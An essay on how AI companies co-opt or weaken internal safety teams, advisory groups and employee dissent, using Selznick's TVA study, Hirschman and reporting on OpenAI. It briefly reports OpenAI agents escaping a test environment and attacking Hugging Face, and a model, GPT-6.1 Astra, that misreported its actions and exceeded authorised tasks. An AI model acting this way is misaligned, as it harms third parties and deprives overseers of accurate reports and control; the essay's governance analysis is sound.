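# Co-optation of worker and stakeholder representation inside AI developers

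## Who speaks for staff and the public inside an AI company, and what co-optation means

Artificial intelligence companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind decide what to build, how thoroughly to test it and when to release it. Executives make most of these decisions and answer to a board of directors, which answers mostly to investors. People who are not managers also try to influence these decisions through safety teams, panels of outside experts, boards with a public mission, unions, petitions and surveys of the public. Each of these is a form of representation, meaning an arrangement by which some people speak for others' interests in a decision. These representatives may be elected, appointed or self-appointed.

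Sociologists use "co-optation" for one way such an arrangement can fail the people it is meant to serve. An organisation co-opts its critics, or potential critics, when it brings them inside to make them less of a threat without giving them control. In an older, more innocent sense, a committee co-opts a new member when its sitting members fill a vacancy by choosing someone themselves. Both kinds of co-optation occur in AI companies, sometimes in the same body.

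### The bodies

Safety staff are employees whose job is to find, measure or reduce the harms of their employer's AI systems. Some test new models for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks, and others research how to make models behave as their developers intend. Safety staff don't formally represent anyone outside the company. No outside group chose them or can instruct or remove them, and they owe their contractual duties to the company. Outsiders still often treat them as the public's proxy, which is why a resignation from a safety team can make headlines. They can protect the public well without representing it, just as a hospital's infection-control nurse may do more for patients than anyone who formally represents them. But the public has no say in who holds these jobs and no general right to learn what safety staff find.

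An advisory council is a panel of outside experts that a company appoints and whose advice it may reject. Google announced one for AI in March 2019 and closed it nine days later.

Boards and trusts, by contrast, have legal authority over management. OpenAI's non-profit foundation appoints the directors of the business. The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, who own no shares in the company, elect some of its directors. Such bodies have a public mission written into their founding documents, but how they pursue it depends a good deal on who serves on them.

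Unions and petitions come from the employees themselves. A union has firm leverage over an employer only once the employer recognizes it, which means accepting, voluntarily or under a legal order, that the union bargains for a defined group of workers. Even then, the employer must negotiate only on certain subjects, typically pay, hours and working conditions, and in most places it is doubtful whether these include the uses of an AI system. Some employers have also founded their own staff associations, called company unions, which have a long history in other industries. A petition needs no recognition, but the employer has no duty to answer it.

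Finally, public consultations gather ordinary people's views through a survey, an online vote or a panel that meets to deliberate. The company normally picks both the question and the method.

| Body | Who appoints it | Who can end it | Do its decisions bind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety staff | Management | Management | Only as far as company policy provides, and the company can rewrite the policy |
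| Advisory council | Management | Management | No |
| Board or trust with a public mission | Founders at first, later often the sitting members | Depends on the charter; at Anthropic, a large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust | Yes, within its legal powers |
| Recognised union | Employees | Employees, usually by a vote | A signed agreement binds the employer on the subjects it covers |
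| Staff petition | The signatories | The signatories | No |
| Public consultation | The company, or a contractor it hires | The company | No, unless the company commits itself beforehand |

### The Tennessee Valley Authority

The modern meaning of co-optation comes from the sociologist Philip Selznick's *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949), a study of the Tennessee Valley Authority. Congress created the Authority early in the New Deal, in 1933, as a government corporation to dam the Tennessee River, control its floods, sell electricity, and make fertiliser at a First World War munitions works. It also had a loose mandate to improve life in one of the poorest regions of the United States.

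The Authority had enemies from the start. Private electricity companies, facing a publicly owned competitor, fought it in Congress and before the Supreme Court. It was also a newcomer from Washington in a region with a well-organised farm establishment. This included the land-grant colleges (state universities with a duty to teach agriculture), their extension services, which kept an adviser called a county agent in nearly every county, and the American Farm Bureau Federation, a lobby that the county agents had helped to build and that tended to favour better-off farmers. If these groups had turned against the Authority, it would have had little support in the valley and even less in Congress.

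So the Authority brought them in. One of its three directors, Harcourt Morgan, had been president of the University of Tennessee, a land-grant college, and he took charge of agriculture. In 1934 the Authority, the federal Department of Agriculture and the colleges agreed that the Authority would reach farmers through the colleges. The Authority paid for additional county agents and supplied new phosphate fertilisers, which the agents passed on to "test-demonstration" farms, whose private owners agreed to try the fertiliser and let their neighbours see the results. It staffed its own agricultural department largely with people from the extension services, and according to Selznick these recruits continued to side with the colleges. The Authority's leaders publicly justified these arrangements by saying that a federal agency ought to work through the institutions local people already had, which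 they called democracy at the grass roots.

The colleges and the Farm Bureau gained money, staff and something valuable to distribute. They also gained protection from competing New Deal farm agencies, such as the Soil Conservation Service, which dealt with farmers directly, and the Farm Security Administration, which helped poor tenants. The Authority gained a constituency. The Farm Bureau defended it in Washington, and the electricity programme went ahead.

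The Authority changed its own policy in return for this support. At first, when it built a reservoir, it also bought a wide belt of land around the water to keep the shore public for conservation and recreation. The agriculturalists inside the agency kept opposing the removal of farmland from private ownership, and the Authority moved towards buying as little as it could. It also worked to keep the Soil Conservation Service out of the valley. Many people regarded the Authority as the showpiece of the New Deal, yet it opposed other parts of the New Deal on behalf of allies it had taken on for protection.

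Selznick called this informal co-optation, in which an organisation shares power itself with a strong outside group, usually without announcing it. In what he called formal co-optation, the organisation shares only the appearance and burdens of authority and keeps the power. The Authority did this too. Its test-demonstration work gave rise to farmers' soil conservation associations, which by mid-1949 served all but 10 of the valley's 125 counties. The associations mainly bought and handled fertiliser. Participation was very wide, and much of it consisted of administering a programme that other people had designed.

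Informal co-optation doesn't quite fit the definition given at the start, because the farm establishment did get a share of control. Without an adjective, "co-optation" now nearly always means the formal kind. Selznick's less familiar point, that co-optation can change the organisation as well as its critics, is still the more interesting one for AI companies. Which of the two changes depends on what the newcomers bring with them. A company should expect its own policy to change if it gives a seat to a group with money, computer chips or votes in a legislature, but need not if it gives one to eight professors with no following.

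Selznick based his account on work inside the Authority in the early 1940s, where he had access to internal memoranda, interviews and what he called "gossip channels". He admitted that this method left room for error, but thought there was no other way to do the study. He was probably right. Researchers who study AI companies seldom get similar access.

His explanation is more open to dispute than his facts. In a 1948 essay he argued that organisations have needs, beginning with security against the forces around them, and the later book treats co-optation as a way of meeting that need. *Power Plays*, a historical reanalysis of the Authority's creation and early years, instead offers a conflict model that emphasises struggles within the New Deal, the politics of policy networks and "ruthless domination". If that model is correct, saying that the agency adapted is a little misleading, because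 some of its leaders defeated others. The record gives this some support. Harcourt Morgan and David Lilienthal, the director who ran the electricity programme, allied against the chairman, Arthur Morgan (no relation), whom Roosevelt dismissed in 1938.

The disagreement may be narrower than it looks. *Power Relations across Organizations and Fields* (2021) retells the conventional account, in which Selznick's own book led other scholars to study organisations as sites of political struggle among interest groups. The conflict reading is still useful in practice, because an organisation has no needs apart from those of the people in it. When an AI company creates a new council or trust, asking which managers gained from it is more informative than asking what the company needed.

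### Leaving and complaining

Selznick looked at these matters mainly from the organisation's side, while the economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) considers the choices of people who dislike where an organisation is heading. They can leave, which Hirschman called exit, or try to change the organisation from within, which he called voice. Loyalty is the attachment that makes them stay and argue for longer than they otherwise would.

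Exit and voice can undermine each other. Hirschman noticed that Nigeria's state railway stayed bad even though it competed with lorries, when an economist would expect competition to improve it. The shippers who cared most about good service, and who would have complained loudest, had switched to the roads. Because the government covered the railway's losses, its managers hardly missed their money. The same might happen to a safety team. The researchers who worry most about a risk are the most likely to leave, and those who remain are fewer and perhaps milder. But a believable threat to leave also gives voice much of its force, so management is most comfortable when people leave quietly and one at a time.

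The 1970 book assumed that exit generally requires no sacrifice, loyalty aside, while voice takes time and effort. Hirschman later thought this too simple. The protests after the American invasion of Cambodia and the shootings at Kent State University had reminded him that people sometimes want to speak out for its own sake, in which case the effort is part of the attraction. He also recognised that people can lose a lot by leaving for reasons unrelated to loyalty. An AI researcher who would forfeit shares by resigning is one example.

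Hirschman also made a larger assumption. According to *Listen Closely*, a Public Books look back at his 1970 book after fifty years, he was optimistic that governments and firms would heed what they heard. In co-optation, they hear objections and carry on regardless. Hirschman's book gives an example. Some officials in Lyndon Johnson's administration doubted the war in Vietnam. Their colleagues treated them as official dissenters, heard them out politely, and could discount their views in advance because everyone knew what they would say. The doubters could feel that they had done their duty, and they stayed in their posts.

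Co-optation can happen gradually, without anyone planning it. Coy and Hedeen's *A Stage Model of Social Movement Co-optation* (2005) follows the American community mediation movement over about a quarter of a century. The movement arose in the late 1970s as an alternative to courts that people found slow, costly and unresponsive to local needs, and its advocates valued volunteers, social justice and local control. It became an established institution and came, to varying degrees, under the influence of the court system. The paper divides this process into four stages, each with several steps, and discusses the dilemmas activists faced. A single case isn't enough to establish that other movements pass through the same stages, and Coy and Hedeen suggest only that the model may be useful elsewhere "in whole or in part". But their emphasis on degrees seems right, and whether a company has co-opted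 its safety team will often not have a simple yes or no answer.

### A test

Suppose a safety team advises a company to delay a release. A few weeks later the team has stopped objecting, and the product comes out on schedule. Management may have weighed the advice and disagreed in good faith. The team's tests may have run late or gone wrong, an ordinary failure. New evidence may have persuaded the team that the risk was smaller than it had thought. Or the company may keep the team mainly to show others that it has one. These explanations look much the same from outside, and even the people involved may disagree about which is right.

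Motives are hard to observe, so it makes sense to start with things that leave a record. The main ones are who appoints the body's members, who can dismiss them, who pays them, what they may see and publish, and what they can block.

The power to appoint a representative is separate from the power to dismiss one. A president who appoints a judge can't later remove her, and judges do sometimes disappoint the presidents who chose them. Someone whom management can dismiss at will has much less freedom to disagree, whoever appointed them. Compensation includes more than fees and salaries. Shares whose value depends on the next product create a sharper conflict of interest than wages do, and research funding or early access to a model may matter more to an academic adviser than either.

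The most important questions about the body's access to information are whether its members get the raw results before the decision and whether they can ask for material that nobody offered them. The right to publish is probably the easiest safeguard to provide. If outsiders can read a council's advice, ignoring it can be embarrassing even when the council has no veto. Without publication, outsiders are unlikely to be able to tell an honest disagreement from a charade. The power to block also varies. A body may be able to stop a release outright, delay it for a month, or require the board to decide, and somebody else may be able to override it in each case.

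A company can score badly on all six questions and still listen, since plenty of good advice has no legal force. The answers show how easily management could ignore the body. To find out whether it does, we also need to ask whether any decision came out differently because the body existed, such as a release being postponed or a feature abandoned. This is hard to establish. Managers may drop a plan because they know the safety team would object, in which case the team has had real influence but left no visible sign of it. They may also credit a council with a decision they had already made. Dated documents help, especially a plan from before the body gave its advice and another from after. Without those, the best evidence is a decision that had some downside for the company and that management had previously resisted.

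These answers help to sort the cases roughly. Where the disagreement was honest, management can give its reasons, and the body keeps its staff and access afterwards and gets its way on other occasions. Ordinary failure tends to affect parts of the company that have no critics in them as well. If a team loses a third of its people in a year when every department did, the likely cause is money. Real persuasion rests on arguments that also convince competent people who are not on the payroll. In co-optation, the company follows the body's advice only when doing so doesn't require it to give something up, but cites the body in public whether or not it follows the advice. In the worst cases, the members come to serve management's interests themselves, which is capture, or the body is hollowed out, meaning that it keeps its name but loses the staff, information or authority it needs.

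Letting people choose their own representatives evidently isn't enough if the representatives have nothing to decide. In the Tennessee Valley, farmers made up the soil associations, which would be a good answer to the question about appointment. But the associations had little power to block anything, and Selznick found no major policy that depended on them. Policy did change because of the colleges, which hired their own people, had other sources of money and could obstruct any programme that went around them.

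### Representatives with interests of their own

Managers can reasonably object that nobody elected the safety staff. A small team with a veto is no more democratic than a chief executive, who at least has to answer for the whole company. Safety researchers may want a bigger team, more computing power for their own projects, or the good opinion of friends in the field, and advisers may enjoy the access. Elections would not solve this either if Robert Michels was right in 1911 that the leaders of even the most democratic parties grow distant from their members.

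Employees as a group have interests too, and many at AI companies own shares. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors reinstated him and resigned, and within days the board gave way. This was a successful use of employee voice, backed by the threat of exit, but it came while employees were waiting to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion, and the crisis had put that sale in doubt. Many of the signatories may sincerely have thought the board was wrong, but we can't tell from the letter alone how much the money influenced them.

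A body can therefore pass the six-question test and still represent the wrong people, or only some of the people it should. The land-grant colleges had independent money, their own staff and the power to change a federal agency's position, and they claimed to speak for the valley's farmers. But the programme favoured more prosperous farmers and left out the region's Black land-grant colleges.

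## Safety teams: budgets, reorganisations and the power to stop a release

A company that wants less trouble from its safety team seldom has to abolish it. Management sets the team's budget, chooses its head, decides where its members sit and writes the policy that determines how much weight their opinion carries. It can promise the team computing power and then refuse the requests, give the head another job and leave the post empty, or spread the members among product teams, where they work for people with launch dates. It can also keep the team's sign-off on the release checklist but treat it as advice. All of this also happens for innocent reasons, since companies often reorganise departments that have nothing to do with safety. A single reorganisation therefore proves little, but a series of them, such as OpenAI's, is better evidence.

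### Superalignment and the missing chips

In July 2023 OpenAI announced its Superalignment team, which was to work out how people could control AI systems more intelligent than themselves. It was led by Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist at the time, and Jan Leike, a longtime safety researcher. OpenAI promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Compute means computing power, chiefly time on the specialised chips that train and run AI models. Safety researchers need a lot of it because they have to run large models to test ideas about controlling them.

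About six people familiar with the team's work told Kahn (2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*) that it never got close to 20%. OpenAI allotted compute in a quarterly budget, and the team's share was far smaller than promised. Between budgets, researchers could ask for extra "flex" compute, but senior managers routinely turned the team down. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those involved in the decisions.

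The promise was vague. One of Kahn's sources said nobody had ever told the team how to calculate the 20%. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of compute by July 2023. The team might then expect 20 units in each of the four years, or 20 in total, either spread evenly at five a year or with one or two a year for three years and the rest in the fourth. The promise also covered only what the company had secured "to date", so if OpenAI's compute quadrupled, 20 units would be 5% of it. A New Yorker report that Tech Brew summarised in April 2026 put the team's share at around 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware. That would fit the least generous reading, on which most of the compute was due in the fourth year, but the team lasted less than a year.

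The sources disagreed about when the team's shortage of chips began. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted with the board to dismiss Sam Altman, regretted it, and lost his board seat once Altman returned. Sutskever never came back to work. Another source said the shortage had existed from the start. The team may have suffered because Sutskever, its patron, had lost a power struggle, because the company had never budgeted for what it promised, or both. In any case, the team had no enforceable claim to the chips, and the sources thought Sutskever was the only member with enough standing to argue for them.

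Leike resigned in May 2024, days after Sutskever left, and wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI told the remaining members, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them. Goldman (2024), citing Bloomberg, reported that OpenAI folded their work into its broader research.

Kahn's account warrants some caution because the sources were anonymous, and some of them had presumably lost an internal argument over resources. The team had also done some of its work, including a December 2023 paper in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one. But OpenAI could have settled the matter with a single figure, and it did not respond to Kahn's questions. When Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, answered Leike, they instead discussed method, saying they wanted a "very tight feedback loop" and rigorous testing of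 models under development, with less theoretical work on how to make future models safe. This is a respectable research judgement, and it could explain why they no longer wanted to devote a fifth of the company's compute to Superalignment, but not why they did not withdraw the public promise.

### Smaller teams and shorter lives

Nearly half of the OpenAI staff working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AI about as capable as a person at all kinds of tasks) had left by August 2024, according to a former researcher's count in Fortune's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024). This looks like the pattern Hirschman saw on Nigeria's railway, where the customers most likely to press for better service switched to trucks instead.

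OpenAI next disbanded its AGI Readiness team, which advised on how prepared the company and the world were for AGI. The team's head, Miles Brundage, resigned in October 2024 after more than six years at OpenAI, and his staff moved to other departments. He gave limits on what he could publish as one reason for leaving. He also wrote that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready" for AGI.

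A month earlier, on 25 September 2024, Altman had announced a Mission Alignment team under Joshua Achiam to promote the company's stated mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that the company had transferred the team's seven employees to other teams and made Achiam "chief futurist". By August 2026 he had left the company. It is hard to say how much the public lost when the team was disbanded, because it might have held the company to its mission or only handled internal communications. The public description of the team did not mention any say over releases.

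| Team | Dates | What happened to its people |
|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | July 2023 to May 2024 | Both leaders left; OpenAI reassigned about 25 others |
| AGI Readiness | Until October 2024 | Its head left; other departments absorbed the rest |
| Mission Alignment | September 2024 to early 2026 | Seven people moved to other teams; the head took a new title and later left |
| Preparedness | From late 2023; its end, in July 2026, is in dispute | Its head moved to other work; subject leads report to the head of safety |

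Journalists differ on how to count the safety teams that OpenAI has dissolved. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) calls Preparedness the third, leaving out Mission Alignment. *OpenAI scioglie il team che si occupa delle IA ribelli*, from the Italian news agency Adnkronos, also calls it the third, even though it lists all three earlier teams. Whether Preparedness belongs on the list at all matters more than the count.

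### Did OpenAI disband Preparedness?

Preparedness had the most direct bearing on releases. It assessed whether new models posed catastrophic risks, such as helping with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and designed ways to contain those risks. The first version of OpenAI's policy on these risks, the Preparedness Framework, dates from December 2023. It provided for a dedicated team and a Safety Advisory Group, according to *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies.

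The team repeatedly lost its leaders. OpenAI moved the first, the MIT professor Aleksander Mądry, to work on AI reasoning in July 2024. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela and Lilian Weng then oversaw the team's work (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Weng left the company that November, and Candela stepped down in the spring of 2025 to become what he called an intern on a healthcare team. In December 2025 OpenAI advertised the job at a base salary of $550,000 plus equity. It hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic in February 2026, roughly ten months after Candela's move. Scandinaro held the post for about five months.

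In July 2026, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI's head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, was leaving the same month, and an executive in charge of both research and safety would take over the role, according to Chen (2026), in *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*. In August, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July and given senior staff in existing teams responsibility for areas such as biology and cybersecurity.

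An OpenAI spokesperson told several outlets, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," and added that research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. In *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026), Engadget apologised for repeating the original story and said it understood that the only change was Scandinaro's removal as head. The Next Web also printed the denial and admitted that it should have asked for comment first, but noted that the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report.

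Both sides agree that Scandinaro no longer runs Preparedness and now works on AI systems that improve themselves, and that separate people lead on separate risks. They disagree about whether those people still make up a team. It would help to know whether they meet, share a budget and have a common set of results. Because the leads report to one person, the denial weakens one claim in The Next Web's original article, that no single team now has a full view of the risks. But Jain's job is wider than Preparedness, and nobody has named a successor to Scandinaro.

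The change may also have been less new than the report suggested. In April 2025, after Candela stepped down, an OpenAI spokesperson had already described preparedness work as spread across several teams working on capabilities, evaluations and safeguards. If that was accurate, the Financial Times may have reported the end of a long dispersal, and a denial by OpenAI that anything dramatic happened in July would not show that the team was as strong as it had been in 2023. The present evidence does not justify listing Preparedness as dissolved, but the team has lost its dedicated head three times in about two years.

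### The Safety Advisory Group

The same spokesperson said in April 2025 that OpenAI had consolidated "all governance" of safety under the Safety Advisory Group, then chaired by Sandhini Agarwal, who had been at the company for five years. The group reviews test results for each new model the policy covers. It judges how dangerous the model's abilities are and whether the safeguards are good enough, then recommends a release, further tests or stronger protections.

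Under the second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), "OpenAI Leadership" appoints the members and chair of the company's Safety Advisory Group. The framework defines leadership as the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. Members serve for one year, and leadership may reappoint them. The chair makes any final decisions the group needs to make, and OpenAI expects that role to rotate too. Leadership makes the final decision on every release and may accept any remaining risk. It can also decide without the group, which "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions, and the board can reverse them.

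OpenAI justifies the yearly terms as a balance between continuity and fresh perspectives. A permanent chair could indeed grow stale or too close to the people whose models the group reviews. But countries that want an official to resist pressure usually give that official a long term. Governors of the US Federal Reserve serve up to 14 years so that a president can't easily replace those who raise interest rates at a bad moment. A member of the Safety Advisory Group who recommends against a popular launch may need the chief executive's goodwill within months, and in any case still works for the company afterwards.

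The group itself approves the threat models, which describe how a model could lead to severe harm, and makes the final decision when it is unclear whether the policy covers a model. Employees can ask for a summary of its recommendation, subject to limits on sensitive information. These rights are useful, and the employees' right to a summary is unusual. For major releases, OpenAI commits to publishing its test results and the reasoning behind its decision. It has not committed to publishing the group's recommendation, so outsiders can't tell whether the group supported a release or was overruled by leadership.

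Management can also change the rules. The group reviews proposed changes to the framework, but again it can only make recommendations. In May 2026 OpenAI still described the framework as "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026). According to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), the company was rewriting it by 18 August. A company ought to revise its rules after an attack by its own agents, and the new ones could well be stricter, but the group would have no power to insist on that.

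### Google, Microsoft and Meta

Other companies had similar reorganisations earlier. Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell jointly led Google's Ethical AI team and made it well known. Gebru left in December 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. She says Google fired her, while Google said it had accepted her resignation. Google dismissed Mitchell in February 2021, and the team continued under new management.

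Microsoft had an ethics and society team of about 30 people at its peak in 2020. In October 2022 the company moved most of them elsewhere, leaving about seven, and in March 2023 it laid off the rest, as the journalists Zoë Schiffer and Casey Newton reported that month. Microsoft replied that it still had an Office of Responsible AI, which wrote the rules, and that it had added people to this work across its product teams. Former members said their job had been to turn those rules into designs, and that nobody else was doing it. In November 2023 Meta split up its Responsible AI team, moving most members to the group that built its generative AI products, and said it would keep investing in the work.

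In each case the company could truthfully say that responsible-AI work continued. Microsoft's case is the most troubling because the company first moved staff into product teams, then made layoffs five months later, when only seven people were left to defend the team.

### What the staff told researchers

Interview studies give some idea of how such teams work in ordinary times. For *Owning Ethics*, Metcalf, Moss and boyd (2019) interviewed people in Silicon Valley whose job was to handle ethics for their companies. They found that these "ethics owners" worked within assumptions they could not easily challenge: that the best engineers are the right people to solve ethical problems, that the solutions are technical, and that the market limits what a company can afford to do. Someone in that position tends to produce checklists and training, which fit the company's habits, and has trouble proposing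 that the company drop a profitable product.

Rakova and colleagues (2021), in *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality*, interviewed 26 practitioners at 19 organisations. Many said their employers acted mainly in response to outside pressure, such as bad press, and that staff did responsible AI work on top of their normal jobs with little credit. They wanted responsibilities that came with authority, and measures of success that took harm into account.

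*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with 25 people who worked on AI ethics in technology companies and identifies three obstacles. Product launches took priority, ethical benefits were hard to express in the metrics companies use to reward people, and frequent reorganisations broke up the knowledge and personal relationships on which the work depended. Ethics workers often had no formal authority over engineering teams and relied on the trust of someone in the team to get things done. After a reorganisation, they had to build that trust again with new people. Raising a concern therefore became a personal risk, especially for people from marginalised backgrounds.

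This suggests that a reorganisation can weaken a safety team even when nobody means it to. The samples are small, though, and the people in them mostly worked on fairness and similar harms in the years before companies began testing models for catastrophic risks. People who agree to talk about obstacles may also have met more of them than their colleagues. None of the three studies compared companies that have separate teams with companies that don't, so we can't use them to test the reply that companies usually make.

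### Is embedded safety work better?

The companies reply that safety work does more good inside the teams that build the systems. A separate team may write excellent reports that no engineer reads. It learns about a model late, when changes are harder to make, and engineers can come to see its members as internal police. Someone who sits with the engineers hears about a problem while the design can still be changed. The Next Web presents this case fairly, noting that many security organisations have made the same move and called it an improvement. After the Superalignment resignations, Holmes, in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, also took the idea seriously while granting that critics had good reason for doubt. The interviews by Ali and colleagues lend it some support too, because they show how much depends on personal contact with product teams.

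The argument for embedding safety specialists in other teams is strongest for the everyday work of making a model safer, and much weaker for the decision to stop a release. An embedded specialist's manager usually has a launch date and a say in the specialist's promotion, so an objection that is easy to raise early on becomes hard to maintain in the last week before the launch. Banks have dealt with a similar conflict by making traders and their managers responsible for the risks they take, while a separate risk department that reports independently to the bank's leadership checks them. An AI company could likewise embed specialists and keep a separate safety team, since the argument for embedding is not a reason to abolish that team.

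A company could prove its point with fairly simple records. It could count the people whose main job is safety before a reorganisation and again a year later, using the same definition, and compare the change with the growth of the whole company. OpenAI could start with the 25 or so people from Superalignment, whom it said it had folded into its broader research arm. A company could also show that its safety specialists still get raw test results from every team before a decision, including teams they don't sit with. It could name the person who must sign off on a release and report how often leadership went ahead without that signature. The most persuasive record would be a list of releases that the company delayed or abandoned on safety grounds, with the planned dates, and a long list would make us worry less about a low headcount.

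### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Internal tests had found more deceptive behaviour than in the previous model. GPT-6.1 Astra sometimes failed to report its actions accurately, and it went beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. Jain said it "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). The model gave up less often on hard tasks, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*, but OpenAI did not think this made up for the problems.

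The decision came at a bad time for OpenAI commercially. It was just before the company's developer conference, where it likes to have something to show, and on the day that its main rival, Anthropic, launched a new model, as Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* points out. OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares to the public. The company had set a release date and then held the model back after a test result, which is close to the kind of record sought in the previous section. It did so about two months after the reorganisation that had supposedly removed its capacity for restraint, and the executive who explained the decision was the one the preparedness leads now reported to. This is evidence against the view that OpenAI's safety staff no longer have real influence.

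After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI also paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks, including certain training for the earlier model GPT-6 Astra, and held back one large training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). It was also monitoring its models more closely, which Constantin says took about 20% extra compute. The figure happens to match the percentage OpenAI once promised to Superalignment, though the two percentages measure different things. Spending on monitoring is still spending on safety, even if no independent team controls it.

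The case isn't decisive. OpenAI was under heavy outside pressure by then, with a Senate hearing due that week and Florida's attorney general asking a court to stop it from deploying new models without external checks. Management might have made the same decision with a much weaker safety team. The press accounts also don't report what the Safety Advisory Group recommended, or whether anyone senior had wanted to go ahead.

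The other difficulty is that the safety staff and the sales staff had reason to agree. A model that misreports its own work is dangerous, but it is also a bad product, because customers who hand an agent a long task want to know what it did. A model that customers want and that is dangerous mainly to other people would be a harder test. GPT-6 Astra is closer to that case. On 1 September OpenAI placed it at the framework's "Critical" level for cybersecurity, meaning that it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The company had delayed parts of its development and release by several weeks while it strengthened the safeguards. It then judged them sufficient and announced that it would release the model soon, with its most advanced cyber abilities limited at first to a small group of testers.

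## Contracts, equity and dismissal: what it costs an employee to object

OpenAI could shelve GPT-6.1 Astra only because somebody had tested it and reported bad results. The people who do this work usually own equity in the company and have signed a confidentiality agreement. In most of the United States, their employer can also dismiss them without giving a reason. These terms apply from the day an employee joins, so they can discourage objections long before a problem arises.

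### What a researcher stands to lose

AI companies pay researchers partly in equity, meaning shares or similar rights that gain value as the company does. Equity normally vests, or becomes the employee's own, in instalments over several years. Employees who resign or lose their jobs during that time keep what has vested and forfeit the rest. This discourages employees from objecting even without a special contract clause, and more so as the share price rises.

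Even vested shares in a private company are hard to sell because they have no public market. Employees generally wait for a tender offer, in which the company arranges for investors to buy shares from staff. The company decides when to hold one and who may take part. CNBC reported in June 2024 that OpenAI had let current employees sell up to $10 million of shares in some tender offers but former employees only $2 million, and that it had agreed to treat them alike in future. A stock-market listing would reduce the company's control over sales, since shareholders could eventually sell to anyone, so the months before a listing are an especially bad time to fall out with one's employer. In September 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic were planning to list within a year, according to a New York Times report in The Irish Times.

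Suppose, with invented numbers, that a researcher would forfeit $2 million in equity if she lost her job, and that objecting publicly has a 10% chance of getting her fired. Her expected cost is $200,000. Suppose the objection also has a one-in-a-thousand chance of preventing an accident that would do $1 billion of damage. The expected benefit is $1 million, five times her cost, but it is spread across the whole public, and her own share is less than a cent. If she considers only her own interests, she'll keep quiet. The $200,000 probably understates her cost if the shares are most of what she owns, since people routinely pay insurers more than the expected loss to avoid much smaller risks.

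A rival company might make up $1.6 million of her loss to recruit her, which would reduce her expected cost to $40,000. Some researchers are in this position. Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, describes companies so short of top scientists that the most elite have received pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, with favourable vesting schedules and wide freedom to post opinions on X. Researchers and other employees told Curi that they had helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers, though OpenAI attributed its positions to what it was seeing in its own technology. The people who are hardest to replace hold this bargaining power. A junior policy analyst has much less, as does an engineer on a work visa who may have 60 days to find another job or leave the country.

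### OpenAI's exit agreements

Employees at almost any technology company risk losing unvested equity, but at OpenAI they also risked losing vested equity. On 17 May 2024, the week Sutskever and Leike resigned, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement with a lifelong non-disparagement clause, which forbade them to criticise the company. The agreement also forbade them to mention that the clause existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and later broke the agreement, could lose their vested equity.

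Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left in April, refused. He stood to lose nearly $2 million, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026), and by his own account this was about 85% of his family's wealth. After his case, outsiders could no longer assume that other former employees who stayed silent had little to complain about.

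Sam Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that he hadn't known about the provision, and that he was embarrassed by it. Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to take back vested equity. Within a week of the first story, OpenAI told CNBC that it would not cancel vested equity even if people refused to sign. It also said it would remove the non-disparagement terms from its standard exit papers and release former employees from them, except where the promise had been mutual (relayed in Portfolio.hu, *Visszavonta vitatott kilépési záradékát az OpenAI*, 2024).

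OpenAI had never carried out its threat to take people's shares, but this is a weaker defence than it sounds, because the company never has to take them if nearly everyone signs and keeps quiet. Kokotajlo helped to change the policy at real risk to himself, but his private refusal to sign wasn't enough. OpenAI withdrew the terms only after a journalist published them.

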